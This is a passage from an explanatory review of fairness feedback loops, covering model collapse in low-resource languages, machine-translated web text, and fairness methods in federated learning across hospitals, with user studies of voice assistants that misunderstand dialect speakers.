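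Equal volumes are plausible when a website translates all its pages into dozens of languages, since each language receives about the same number of words. They are less plausible for text that people generate for their own use, because a language with more users will have more of it. If generated text grew in proportion to human text, its share would be the same in all three languages.

### Erasing a group from generated images

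In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested fairly directly whether collapse harms some groups more than others. They trained chains of models on four image datasets, two of digits, which they coloured to create artificial groups, and two of faces. In one type of chain, each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned to generated images. In the other, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images. The digit chains ran for 40 generations and the face chains for five to ten.

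In the classifier chains, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and treatment of the groups became more unequal. Chains with generators deteriorated faster. The generated pictures stopped being useful for training classifiers after 15 generations for one set of digits, after five for the other, and within one to five for faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces grouped by gender, the minoritised group's share of generated pictures eventually fell to zero.

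Collapse didn't always erase the smaller group. FairFace, the other collection of faces, kept its balance of groups while the pictures deteriorated badly. One set of digits converged on a shape like an 8 in both colours. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that which category will dominate is hard to predict. They also call their design a worst case, because all the generated data came from the immediately preceding models. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline.

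Developers could easily miss such a decline. When the researchers tested each classifier in the first type of chain against labels from its predecessor, accuracy looked nearly perfect and one of the main measures of unfairness was near zero. They saw the decline only when they used the original data for comparison.

Wyllie and colleagues tried to counteract this compounding with a sampling method called STAR. To fill a training batch of 100 pictures, the method draws perhaps 125 candidates, sorts them by group and label, and tries to take equal numbers from each category, or 25 pictures each if there are four categories. A category that makes up 4 percent of the candidates can supply only about five, so the method fills the gap with a random selection of the remaining candidates. A larger pool would allow a stronger correction but require more computation.

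In the classifier chains, this selection reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator produced too few usable pictures of people who weren't white to select from. In the chains with generators, selecting the generators' training data usually preserved the balance of groups better than selecting the classifiers' data. But repeated selection sends a small group's pictures through more rounds of generation and labelling, which can damage them further. Small languages would face a comparable difficulty, because no sampling method can recover sentences that nobody has collected.

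### The case that small languages suffer first

In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) apply these worries to languages and cultures, arguing that model collapse will reach "low-resource communities" first and affect them most severely. The term covers communities with little data online and those without the money or computing power to collect data and train models.

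Jarvis and colleagues conjecture that the amount of text a community writes online will depend on its resources, while the amount it generates with machines will depend on its population, because generating text is cheap. Suppose two communities of equal size each generate 50 million words a year, but people in one write 450 million words online and people in the other write 50 million. Generated text then makes up 10 percent of new text in the first community and 50 percent in the second. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30 percent of internet content was machine-generated in 2025, but give no breakdown by language. They also concede that if the generated share were the same in every language, model collapse might at first be worse for languages with more data, because its effect on performance grows with the amount of data.

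Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people conservative wages to produce the training data for large language models would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. Wealthy communities could respond to model collapse by buying more human text, while others might have to rely on generated text. Some communities might deliberately generate text to preserve their language's share of multilingual datasets. However, the estimate is for very large datasets, and a small corpus needs far fewer new words to change its balance.

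The third premise is that generated data make each additional example less useful. Jarvis and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which reducing the loss tenfold takes ten times as much data if all the data are real, and 100 times as much if a tenth are synthetic. Communities with little data would then need even more of it. Jarvis and colleagues accept that the model may be pessimistic, since its result depends on the assumed quality of the synthetic data. The Whisper recogniser that improved after training mostly on its predecessor's transcripts is a counterexample to any such general rule.

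Attempts to clean training data could backfire. Filters that detect generated text may mistake unusual human writing for it. The filter for one well-known web collection removed any text containing one of about 400 "bad words", including writing by marginalised groups who had reclaimed some of those words.

### The GPT-2 test

In an experiment of their own, which they call preliminary, Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian, meaning that the model predicted them better. After they added generated sentences in each language, the perplexity distributions for all the languages shifted lower and began to overlap. They interpret this as a sign that collapse makes languages more alike and affects low-resource ones most.

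But the two languages they name as worst affected, Swedish and Polish, both have a lot of text online, and Polish has around 40 million speakers. Albanian has much less text and started with higher perplexity than English or French, so on their account it should have been affected more than either Swedish or Polish.

The measurement is also a poor test of the argument. OpenAI trained GPT-2 almost entirely on English, so a sentence's perplexity depends heavily on how much it resembles English and is a weak indicator of how much text exists in its language. GPT-2's own output also tends to have low perplexity when GPT-2 scores it, so adding that output would lower the typical perplexity even if no model ever learned from it. Jarvis and colleagues do not describe retraining a model on the mixture. They added the same number of generated sentences to every language, which leaves the first premise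 untested. The figure's caption gives 15,000 original sentences and 5,000 generated ones, but the main text gives 16,000 and 2,000.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued a year earlier that much of the alarm about model collapse comes from the term's imprecision. They examined 28 papers and found eight definitions in three families. Some define collapse as a rise in average loss, others as a change in the range of what models produce, and one as a decline in the value of additional data.

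Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth round of training on synthetic data and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another team said it was evidence against collapse because the error hadn't continued to rise. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another definition, based on the probability that a single chain of models ends up far from the truth. Developers usually see only one such chain, so an average over many possible chains may be of little use to them.

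Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the studies by how realistic their conditions were and concluded that average loss is unlikely to rise catastrophically, because developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better over time. By their formula, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains in Shumailov's simple model is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

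Jarvis and colleagues reply that many languages don't have this reserve of data. A corpus of 10 million words is about a hundred million times smaller, so total collapse would arrive roughly a hundred million times sooner if the variety were similar. That would still take millions of generations, more than any chain of models will ever have. Their argument is much stronger for rare forms, which may occur only a few times in a small corpus and can disappear within ten generations.

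The two papers largely agree on this point. Schaeffer and colleagues write that real but rare data "will be lost, but how many and how quickly is unclear", and that subgroups often bear the harm. They note that leading AI companies already hold large amounts of human text from before generated text was common. Jarvis and colleagues answer that this text mainly protects the languages those companies had already collected, and that existing curated datasets for thousands of smaller languages would not be enough.

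### Machine translation on the web

Websites were publishing machine-translated text long before chatbots existed. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped sentences that are translations of each other, so a sentence available in eight languages forms a group of eight. They found 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text were in groups averaging 4.0, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

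| Languages in the group | Share of translated sentences | Average quality score | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Translations in larger groups were of lower quality, which Thompson and colleagues take as evidence that machines produced them. They looked up a sample of the conversation and opinion sentences from the largest groups and found that most came from low-quality English articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers translated these articles into many languages to earn advertising revenue. If so, a model of a small language may learn from bad translations of poor articles.

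The rows for three or more languages add up to 57 percent of the translated sentences, not of the whole web. In the underlying web data, 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones had at least one translation. These shares include originals and human translations. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages, but they had no totals for the 36 languages with the least text, so they couldn't calculate shares for these. They also estimated quality only for pairs of large languages, so the conclusion about small ones is partly an extrapolation.

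The web pages in the study date from December 2017 to February 2020. Machine translation has improved since then and the amount of generated text has grown, but the study can't show which change matters more. It shows that developers who collect web text in a small language risk collecting a lot of machine output. The researchers didn't train any models on the text, so how much worse such models become is still unknown from this study. The results also suggest that sentences that appear in many languages are good candidates for removal.

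The smallest languages may escape this problem because no translation system covers them. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices and software. Their speakers have trouble producing digital text at all, so human-written text is scarce even before any machine-generated text contaminates it.

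### Wikipedias with few editors

Wikipedia influences language models more than its size suggests. Thompson and colleagues note that developers usually count high-quality sources such as Wikipedia several times in training, which would also multiply the effect of any errors in them.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia shows how such errors accumulate. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed to the edition over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Other people added machine-translated text, first from experimental Greenlandic systems and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic, had to find and delete it. There was eventually a proposal to close the site and move the remaining content elsewhere, partly because the site risked misrepresenting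 the language.

Editions with more editors can set and enforce rules. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports on an organisation whose paid translators used machine translation to publish more than 1,500 articles. Wikipedia's editors decided to block any of the organisation's translators who received four warnings within six months for content that failed verification and then made another such error. They could also delete a blocked translator's work unless an editor in good standing took responsibility for it. Enforcing a rule like this requires people who can read the language and have time to check the sources.

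Differences in the number of editors could therefore compound too. A small language may have worse translation systems and fewer people to correct the text they produce. The Greenlandic case shows only that bad machine output entered a source that developers commonly use, not whether that output reached a later model or how it affected one. Developers might also exclude an edition they know to be unreliable, which would keep its errors out of the model but leave it with even less Greenlandic.

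### Generated text as a remedy

Researchers also generate text on purpose to help languages with little data. McGiff and Nikolov (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 54 studies of language generation, many of which tried to compensate for scarce data. One common method is back-translation. To build a system that translates English into Tamil, for example, developers take Tamil sentences written by people, machine-translate them into English, and train the new system to turn the English back into the original Tamil. Only the input is machine-generated, so the system still learns to produce Tamil that people wrote. This avoids the most direct route to collapse, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's output.

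The review has less evidence on the languages most at risk. Only about half of the studies compared the results of adding generated data, and the studies didn't evaluate their systems consistently. They covered 295 languages, but most often Bengali and Hindi, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers. Success with those languages may not carry over to a language with 60,000 speakers, which may have too few human-written sentences to start from and too few readers to check the results.

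## Hospitals and other institutions that train a model together

Privacy laws often prevent hospitals from pooling their patient records. Federated learning lets them train a model together while each hospital keeps its records and sends a central server only its updates to the model. The participants, called clients, can also be banks, government agencies or phones. Unlike most users of a speech recogniser, a hospital can also train a model on its own data. Even if a shared model serves a small hospital worse than a large one, it can still be better than any model the small hospital could train alone.

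### Why large clients have more influence

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed federated learning for mobile devices. In each round, the server sends the current model to a set of clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the updated version, and the server averages these versions to produce the next model. The usual algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), weights client $k$ by its number of records $n_k$:

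$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the version that client $k$ returns and $n$ is the total number of records. This is average-loss training with institutions as the groups, so a hospital with 9,000 records has nine times the weight of one with 1,000.

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out a second advantage of having more data. Each institution processes its records in batches, often of a fixed size, and adjusts the model after each batch. With batches of 100, the larger hospital makes 90 adjustments in one pass through its data and the smaller one makes 10. If every adjustment moved the model equally far, the larger hospital would have 81 times as much influence on the average, because it would make nine times as many adjustments and its result would get nine times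 the weight. The real ratio is probably lower, since adjustments tend to shrink as a model comes to fit the local data.

There is no strong reason to treat the size-weighted mixture as the right target. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, note that whether a phone takes part in training can depend on whether it is charging or connected to the internet. The mixture then reflects who was available during training, which may differ from who will use the model.

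Xu and Leung (2026), in *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control*, tested different weights in a simulation with synthetic patient records. Ten Canadian sites had 37,287 records between them, and three American sites had 974. Size-weighting gave the American sites a weight of about 0.03 and a loss of 0.857. Their loss fell to 0.435 when all 13 sites had equal weight, and to 0.340 when the American sites had a weight of 2. The Canadian loss was 0.985 with size-weighting and 0.981 with the American weight at 2, but it rose above 1.6 when that weight exceeded 10. Compared with a weight of 2, size-weighting therefore made the American loss much higher without lowering the Canadian loss. But it isn't clear that the model served the American sites worse, because their loss was lower than the Canadian one even under size-weighting, and losses on such different kinds of record are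 hard to compare.

### When a small hospital would do better alone

Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, calculated the errors of clients who share a model. In their basic case, each hospital wants to estimate a local average, such as how long its patients stay. A hospital with few records has a noisy estimate. Combining it with another hospital's estimate reduces the noise but also pulls it towards the other hospital's patients, who may be different. If a small hospital with $n_s$ records and a large one with $n_l$ use size-weighted averaging, the small one's expected squared error is

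$$\frac{\mu}{n_s+n_l} + 2\sigma^2\left(\frac{n_l}{n_s+n_l}\right)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the noise in a single record and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true averages vary between hospitals. The first term falls as the large hospital gains data, but the second rises.

The paper's example has $\mu=10$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a small hospital with 6 records. The table also includes a personalised version, in which each hospital averages the two estimates using the weights that suit it best. Those figures come from applying the paper's formula to the same example.

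| Large hospital's records | Small: alone | Small: shared | Small: personalised | Large: alone | Large: shared | Large: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.440 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.96 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.234 |

When the hospitals share one estimate, the small hospital's error rises as the large one gets more data, even though the small one has lost no data. This resembles the strongest of Merton's claims, that the poorer party becomes worse off in absolute terms. The small hospital instead benefits from every record the large one adds if each hospital has a personalised estimate.

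If hospitals can leave the group, the small hospital's loss is limited. With two hospitals, the formula implies that a shared estimate helps both or neither, so both would stop sharing once it began to hurt them. Donahue and Kleinberg prove a related result for groups of any size. If no member would do better alone, a member with a fifth of another's data has at most five times the other's error, which still allows a large gap.

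A small experiment suggests that joint training can also narrow gaps. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) used FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each client's model close to the shared one.

| Hospital | Patients | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 242 | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Hungary | 205 | 78.2% | 84.7% |
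| VA Long Beach | 160 | 76.3% | 85.8% |
| Switzerland | 98 | 74.8% | 83.2% |

The two smallest hospitals gained the most, and the gap between Cleveland and Switzerland fell from 7.7 points to 3.1. The samples are tiny, and a gain of 8.4 points is about eight patients in 98. Still, the result is evidence against any general claim that shared models leave small hospitals further behind.

### How a poor model might affect a hospital's later records

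In *Anti-Matthew FL*, Gao, Yao and Wei (2023) argue that when hospitals with different patients train a model together, high-resource hospitals dominate the training, so a low-resource hospital receives a model that fits its patients badly. The model's predictions may be inaccurate or biased against some patients, which could affect later diagnoses and keep the hospital short of good data. They also suggest that a fairer model would improve a disadvantaged hospital's reputation, which would indirectly help it produce valuable data.

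The simulations above support the first half of this argument. The second half is less certain, because a hospital's supply of records depends mainly on how many patients it treats. People may stop using a voice assistant that works badly, but a patient with chest pain is unlikely to avoid the local hospital because its software is inaccurate. The records are more likely to fall in quality than in number. If a model misses some cases of a disease and doctors order no further tests, those patients are labeled healthy in the next training set. Doctors can prevent this by confirming every diagnosis independently. Some outcomes, such as death in intensive care, are recorded whatever the model predicted.

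### The case for rewarding contributions

Contribution fairness, which its defenders often call collaborative fairness, is the principle that each participant should receive a model that performs in proportion to the data it supplied. In ordinary federated learning, every client gets the same model. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) call this "obviously unfair" because clients don't contribute equally.

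Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, base their case partly on the cost of data. Clinical trial data, for example, take a lot of time and money to collect. If every client gets the same reward, none has much reason to pay for better data. Some may become free-riders, which send random numbers as updates and still receive the finished model.

The other main concern is that large clients will refuse to join. Several banks might want to work together on a credit model for small businesses, but a large bank could lose market share if its data improved its smaller rivals' models. Without the large bank, the small ones would have a worse model too. A scheme that favours the large bank could then leave all the banks better off than no cooperation. Both papers offer the banks only as an illustration and cite no bank that refused for this reason.

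Lyu and colleagues have the server keep a reputation score for each client. The server tests each client's update on a separate set of examples and raises or lowers the score based on the result. It sends clients with higher scores more of the combined update and removes clients whose scores fall too low. Lyu and colleagues measure fairness as the correlation between the accuracy each client could reach alone, which they use as a proxy for its contribution, and the accuracy of the model it receives.

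This measure doesn't indicate how badly the weakest client does. Suppose three clients contribute 1, 2 and 10 units. Final accuracies of 80.1, 80.2 and 81 percent would correlate perfectly with those contributions, and so would accuracies of 50, 54 and 86 percent.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the client that contributed most received a model about as accurate as ordinary joint training would have produced, so its main reward was that the other clients had worse models. A bank might value that because it competes with the others for customers, but a hospital's patients gain nothing when a neighbouring hospital gets a worse diagnostic model.

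Xu and Lyu's version also creates a small Matthew effect of its own. The server scores each client by how closely its update points in the same direction as the combined update. The score determines both how much of the combined update the client receives and how much its own update counts in the next one. A hospital with unusual patients might start with a low score and lose influence, which would make the combined update resemble its own even less. The server removes clients whose scores fall below a threshold and never readmits them. This excludes free-riders, but it could also exclude a hospital whose records are valuable because they are rare.

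Institutions can reward contributions without giving anyone a worse model. Lyu and colleagues describe schemes that pay clients, for instance according to the Shapley value, which is the average amount a client adds across every order in which clients could join. The time needed to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the number of clients. More recent methods for contribution fairness also use measures other than the amount of data. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) gives more weight to clients whose internal representations of the data are closer to the shared model's, and to clients that have taken part less often.

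### The case for equal performance

Gao and colleagues reject contribution fairness because clients may have little data for historical or unavoidable social reasons. A hospital in a poor district, for example, may have little data because of a budget it didn't choose. They argue that social welfare and equality require treating such clients fairly, and that giving them worse models would deepen their disadvantage. They conclude that a shared model should perform equally well for all clients.

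If the Matthew effect is real, it also weakens the case for contribution fairness, which rewards hospitals according to the data they supply. A hospital might lack good records partly because an earlier model served it badly. Rewarding it less would then penalise it a second time for the same disadvantage.

But not every shortage has such a cause. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) describes three hypothetical hospitals that train a model together to classify brain tumours on scans. If Hospital A is rural and sees few patients, the others might join mainly to help it, which matches John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. If Hospital A couldn't afford good scanners, the hospital network might aim for equal performance. If it had the money but chose to spend less on scans, the network might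 reward the other two. And if each region has different tumours, all three might want the highest average accuracy. In the first three cases, Hospital A looks much the same to the server, as a client with few or poor scans. Neither the size of a dataset nor the accuracy of a client's own model shows whether the cause is poverty or lack of effort.

Large clients may also leave if equal performance means accepting a less accurate model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this sacrifice and intend their approach for collaborations that aim at social welfare. It is better suited to a public hospital network that can require its members to take part than to competing banks.

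### How anti-Matthew fairness works

Anti-Matthew fairness requires a shared model to have nearly equal accuracy and nearly equal decision bias for every client. Decision bias means that the model works better for some groups of a client's patients than for others. A model could have high average accuracy for a client and still miss more cases among Black patients than among white patients.

One of Gao and colleagues' two measures of decision bias, the TPSD, uses the true positive rate, which is the share of actual cases that the model detects. For client $k$ with $M$ groups,

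$$f_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{k,i}-\overline{\mathrm{TPR}}_k\right)^2}$$

The TPSD is the standard deviation of the model's detection rates across groups. If the model detects 80 percent of cases in one group and 70 percent in another, the TPSD is 5 percentage points, or half the gap.

A model satisfies anti-Matthew fairness if, for every client $k$,

$$|l_k-\bar l|\le\epsilon_{vl} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |f_k-\bar f|\le\epsilon_{vb}$$

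where $l_k$ is the client's loss, $\bar l$ and $\bar f$ are the averages over clients, and the two $\epsilon$ terms are limits that the developers choose. Suppose three hospitals have losses of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. The average is 0.60, so with a limit of 0.10 the third hospital's loss is too high. The averages count every client once, whatever its size, which removes the advantage that FedAvg gives to large datasets.

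These conditions alone would accept a model that was equally biased everywhere, so Gao and colleagues add a limit on each client's own bias, $f_k\le\epsilon_b$. Training then has three stages:

1. The server lowers the average loss while keeping every client's decision bias under the limit.
2. It brings the clients' losses closer together, and likewise their biases, without letting the average loss rise.
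3. It lowers the highest loss without raising any other client's, until no client can improve unless another gets worse. Economists call such a state Pareto optimal.

At each step, each client sends the server the direction in which its loss would fall fastest. The server combines these into one direction that improves the current target without worsening the quantities it has to protect. This is guaranteed only for small enough steps, and the limits may conflict so that no model satisfies them all.

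### Agnostic federated learning, q-FFL and Ditto

Earlier methods also tried to improve performance for badly served clients. Mohri and colleagues' agnostic federated learning (AFL) prepares for any mixture of clients that the model might encounter:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_{k}\lambda_k L_k(\theta)$$

The maximum is over the possible mixtures, each with weights $\lambda_k$ that add up to one. If every mixture is possible, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss $L_k$, so AFL minimises that client's loss. This makes AFL a strict method related to the distributionally robust optimisation mentioned earlier.

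Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, thought it too rigid to attend only to the worst client. Their method, q-FFL, raises each loss to a power:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,L_k(\theta)^{q+1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight. During training, q-FFL multiplies the client's influence by $L_k^q$. If one client's loss is four times another's, its influence per unit of ordinary weight is four times as large at $q=1$ and 16 times as large at $q=2$. Setting $q=0$ gives FedAvg's objective, and a very large $q$ gives AFL's. In the q-FFL paper's experiments, the method reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45 percent on average without lowering average accuracy.

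In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) give each client a personal model $v_k$ as well as a shared one $w^*$:

$$\min_{v_k}\; L_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k-w^*\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises distance from the shared model. At $\lambda=0$, each client trains alone, and a very large $\lambda$ makes all the personal models equal to the shared one.

The thermostat example makes these methods easier to compare. Each group now represents a hospital. Group A has 90 percent of the data and is at −1, and group B is at +1. The results come from solving each method's objective for this example.

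| Method | Setting for A | Setting for B | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.42 | 1.82 |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| AFL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ditto, $\lambda=2$ | −0.90 | +0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Anti-Matthew fairness would also give a setting of 0 here. Ditto gives both hospitals a lower loss than that, but B's loss is still 81 times A's, as it is under FedAvg. Gao and colleagues object that Ditto aims to improve each client's performance but not to reduce the gaps between clients. Whether that matters depends on what drives the suspected loop. If a hospital's records deteriorate because its own model makes many mistakes, Ditto's lower loss would help more than equality would, but the gap itself matters if patients or funders move to whichever hospital has the better model.

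The thermostat example also favors Ditto more than real data would, because in it each hospital knows its own best setting exactly. A real hospital with few records would have to estimate that setting, and its personal model could fit the oddities of those records.

Erraji and colleagues raise another objection to equal losses, which also applied to the constraint for user groups. If one hospital has noisier records, equalising losses may require serving the others worse, which is called levelling down. Erraji and colleagues propose equalising the loss gap instead, the difference between a client's loss under the shared model and the lowest loss it could reach with its own data. If those lowest losses are 0.2 for one hospital and 0.5 for another, losses of 0.25 and 0.55 under the shared model would count as fair because both gaps are 0.05.

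But a hospital's records may be noisy because it couldn't afford good equipment, and equalising loss gaps would take that disadvantage as given. If developers turn the fairness setting up too far, the method can also make the model worse for better-served clients without helping the worst-served ones. It weights each client according to how its loss gap compares with the others', and the weight can become negative. With two clients whose gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, and a fairness setting of 1, the paper's formula gives the better-served client a weight of −0.6, so training would push the model away from fitting that client's data. Erraji and colleagues report that beyond a certain setting, reducing the differences further no longer helps the worst-served clients.

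Other recent methods try to reduce differences in accuracy without lowering average accuracy as much. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, penalise variation between the directions in which clients would adjust the model. They report more even accuracy across clients and average accuracy at least as high as that of other fair methods.

### Results for hospitals and states

Gao and colleagues tested their method on four datasets. The most relevant is eICU, which contains records from American intensive care units. Each of 11 hospitals is a client, and race is the protected attribute. The dataset with the most clients is based on census data and is used to predict who has public health insurance. It has 51 clients, which the paper describes as states, and gender is the protected attribute. In the table, FCFL is an earlier method that tries to reduce decision bias and even out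 accuracy between clients, and spread is the standard deviation across clients, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Mean accuracy | Spread of accuracy | Mean TPSD | Spread of TPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hospitals | FedAvg | 65.6% | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| | q-FFL | 65.7% | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| | Ditto | 63.1% | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| | FCFL | 65.5% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| | Anti-Matthew FL | 65.3% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
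| 51 states | FedAvg | 70.2% | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| | q-FFL | 58.9% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| | Ditto | 65.8% | 5.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| | FCFL | 62.9% | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| | Anti-Matthew FL | 62.4% | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

For the hospitals, the method cut the spread of accuracy by more than half but lowered average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. A hospital one standard deviation below the mean would have had about 61 percent accuracy under FedAvg and 63 percent under the new method. So the hospitals with low accuracy probably gained, although the averages don't show whether they were the ones with the least data.

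Most of that improvement may come from the first stage, which counts every hospital equally and limits decision bias but does not require equal accuracy. When Gao and colleagues ran only that stage, the spread between hospitals was already down to 2.2 points. The full method did more to even out decision bias, whose spread fell from 2.6 points to 2.0.

The drop in accuracy was much larger for the states, where the mean fell by almost eight points compared with FedAvg. The paper reports a loss of 0.7 percent on this dataset, but only in comparison with other methods that also reduce decision bias. A state one standard deviation below the mean would have had an accuracy of about 62 percent under FedAvg and 58.5 percent under the new method. Probably few, if any, of the worst-served states gained, and much of the added equality came from lower accuracy in the better-served states. On an artificial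 dataset with two clients, mean accuracy fell from 77 to 63 percent.

The other methods did not perform as their papers would suggest. q-FFL barely changed the results for hospitals and lowered accuracy by 11 points for the states, while Ditto was less accurate than FedAvg on both. Their results depend heavily on settings such as $q$ and $\lambda$, so other values might have produced a different ranking.

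Unreliable clients are a risk for fair methods. Li and colleagues warn in *Ditto* that giving extra weight to badly served clients can make a model fit corrupted data, while filters against corrupted data can remove rare but useful updates. Gao and colleagues tested their method against unreliable clients by having four of the 11 hospitals send random updates. Mean accuracy was 65.1 percent with their method and 51.3 percent with FedAvg. This partly answers the worry about free-riders, since the four hospitals didn't ruin the model, but they would still have received it without contributing anything useful.

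Gao and colleagues excluded every hospital with fewer than 1,500 records from the hospital test, which left out the small hospitals that the argument is mainly about. The largest hospital in the heart disease study had 242 patients. A very small hospital has too little data as well as a low weight in training. Its measured loss may be misleading because it has so few records, and a method that equalises measured losses would then fit the model to random variation in those records.

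The experiments also didn't test the feedback loop. Training took 2,000 rounds, but the clients used the same fixed records in every round. No hospital used a model to diagnose patients and then trained on the results, and none could leave or collect less data. The results are evidence about whether a shared model can serve clients more equally, but they don't show that a badly fitting model degrades a hospital's later data, which remains an assumption.

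## Whether the loop has been observed, and what works against it

Researchers have measured unequal error rates many times, and they have used proofs and simulations to show what follows if badly served users leave. They have much less field evidence that these users actually leave, or that their departure makes the next model worse. Some of that evidence comes from self-reports rather than observed behavior.

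### How people respond to voice systems that misunderstand them

Many people who have trouble with voice systems keep using them and change how they speak. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they modified their speech so devices would understand them, for example by avoiding slang. These changes were self-reported, and the study included only people who used voice technology at least a few times a month, had experienced errors and believed the errors happened because of how they spoke. It therefore can't show how common such changes are among African Americans, or how many people had already stopped using the technology.

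A larger survey has the same limitation. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) analysed answers from 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast, all of whom said they used voice technology regularly. Most reported having to adjust constantly to get basic functions to work. Respondents also said they were very willing to help improve the systems. If they did, a badly served group could supply more data than before, contrary to the third premise. But people may say yes in a survey without ever making a recording.

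In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, researchers observed Black older adults asking a Google Home speaker for health information. When participants realised that the device wouldn't understand them, some dropped the question and asked something entirely different. Others switched to a way of speaking that they expected it to recognise. One participant used Amazon's Echo Dot a lot, despite saying that it understood them just a little better and still often failed.

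The evidence that people quit altogether is mostly anecdotal. In interviews for *It's not a representation of me* (2025), one person with an African accent described abandoning a voice assistant after repeated failures. Another interviewee could set a timer only after switching from an Indian accent to an American one. The review *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which high error rates led Black participants, but not white ones, to rate voice assistants less favourably. However, people who rate a product poorly may still use it.

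Liang and Wassink also cite other researchers who report that about 76 percent of people who find the effort and worry of voice assistants excessive will never return to them. The loop depends on how much more often badly served users leave than well-served ones. The 76 percent figure doesn't measure this because it covers only people who have already reached that point. If 5 percent of well-served users and 20 percent of badly served users reached it, for example, about 4 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second would leave for good. A company could measure the difference by recording the error rate each user experiences and checking who still uses the product some months later.

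Users who stay but change their speech may also weaken the next training set. African American English has a habitual "be", as in "she be working", meaning she works regularly. Liang and Wassink cite research showing that speech recognisers misinterpret or ignore it. If speakers avoid it when they talk to devices, the recordings will contain few examples of it, and a retrained model will have little chance to learn it. A developer who only counted recordings would not notice this shortage. This effect on training data is an inference from how people say they behave, since none of these studies examined a later model.

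People can also stop using a system for some tasks but not others. Several participants in Mengesha and colleagues' study were dissatisfied because they ended up doing a task by hand, such as typing a message they had tried to dictate. If they kept using voice commands only for timers, the company would still count them as users but would no longer collect their longer, more natural sentences.

### AI use in countries with low-resource languages

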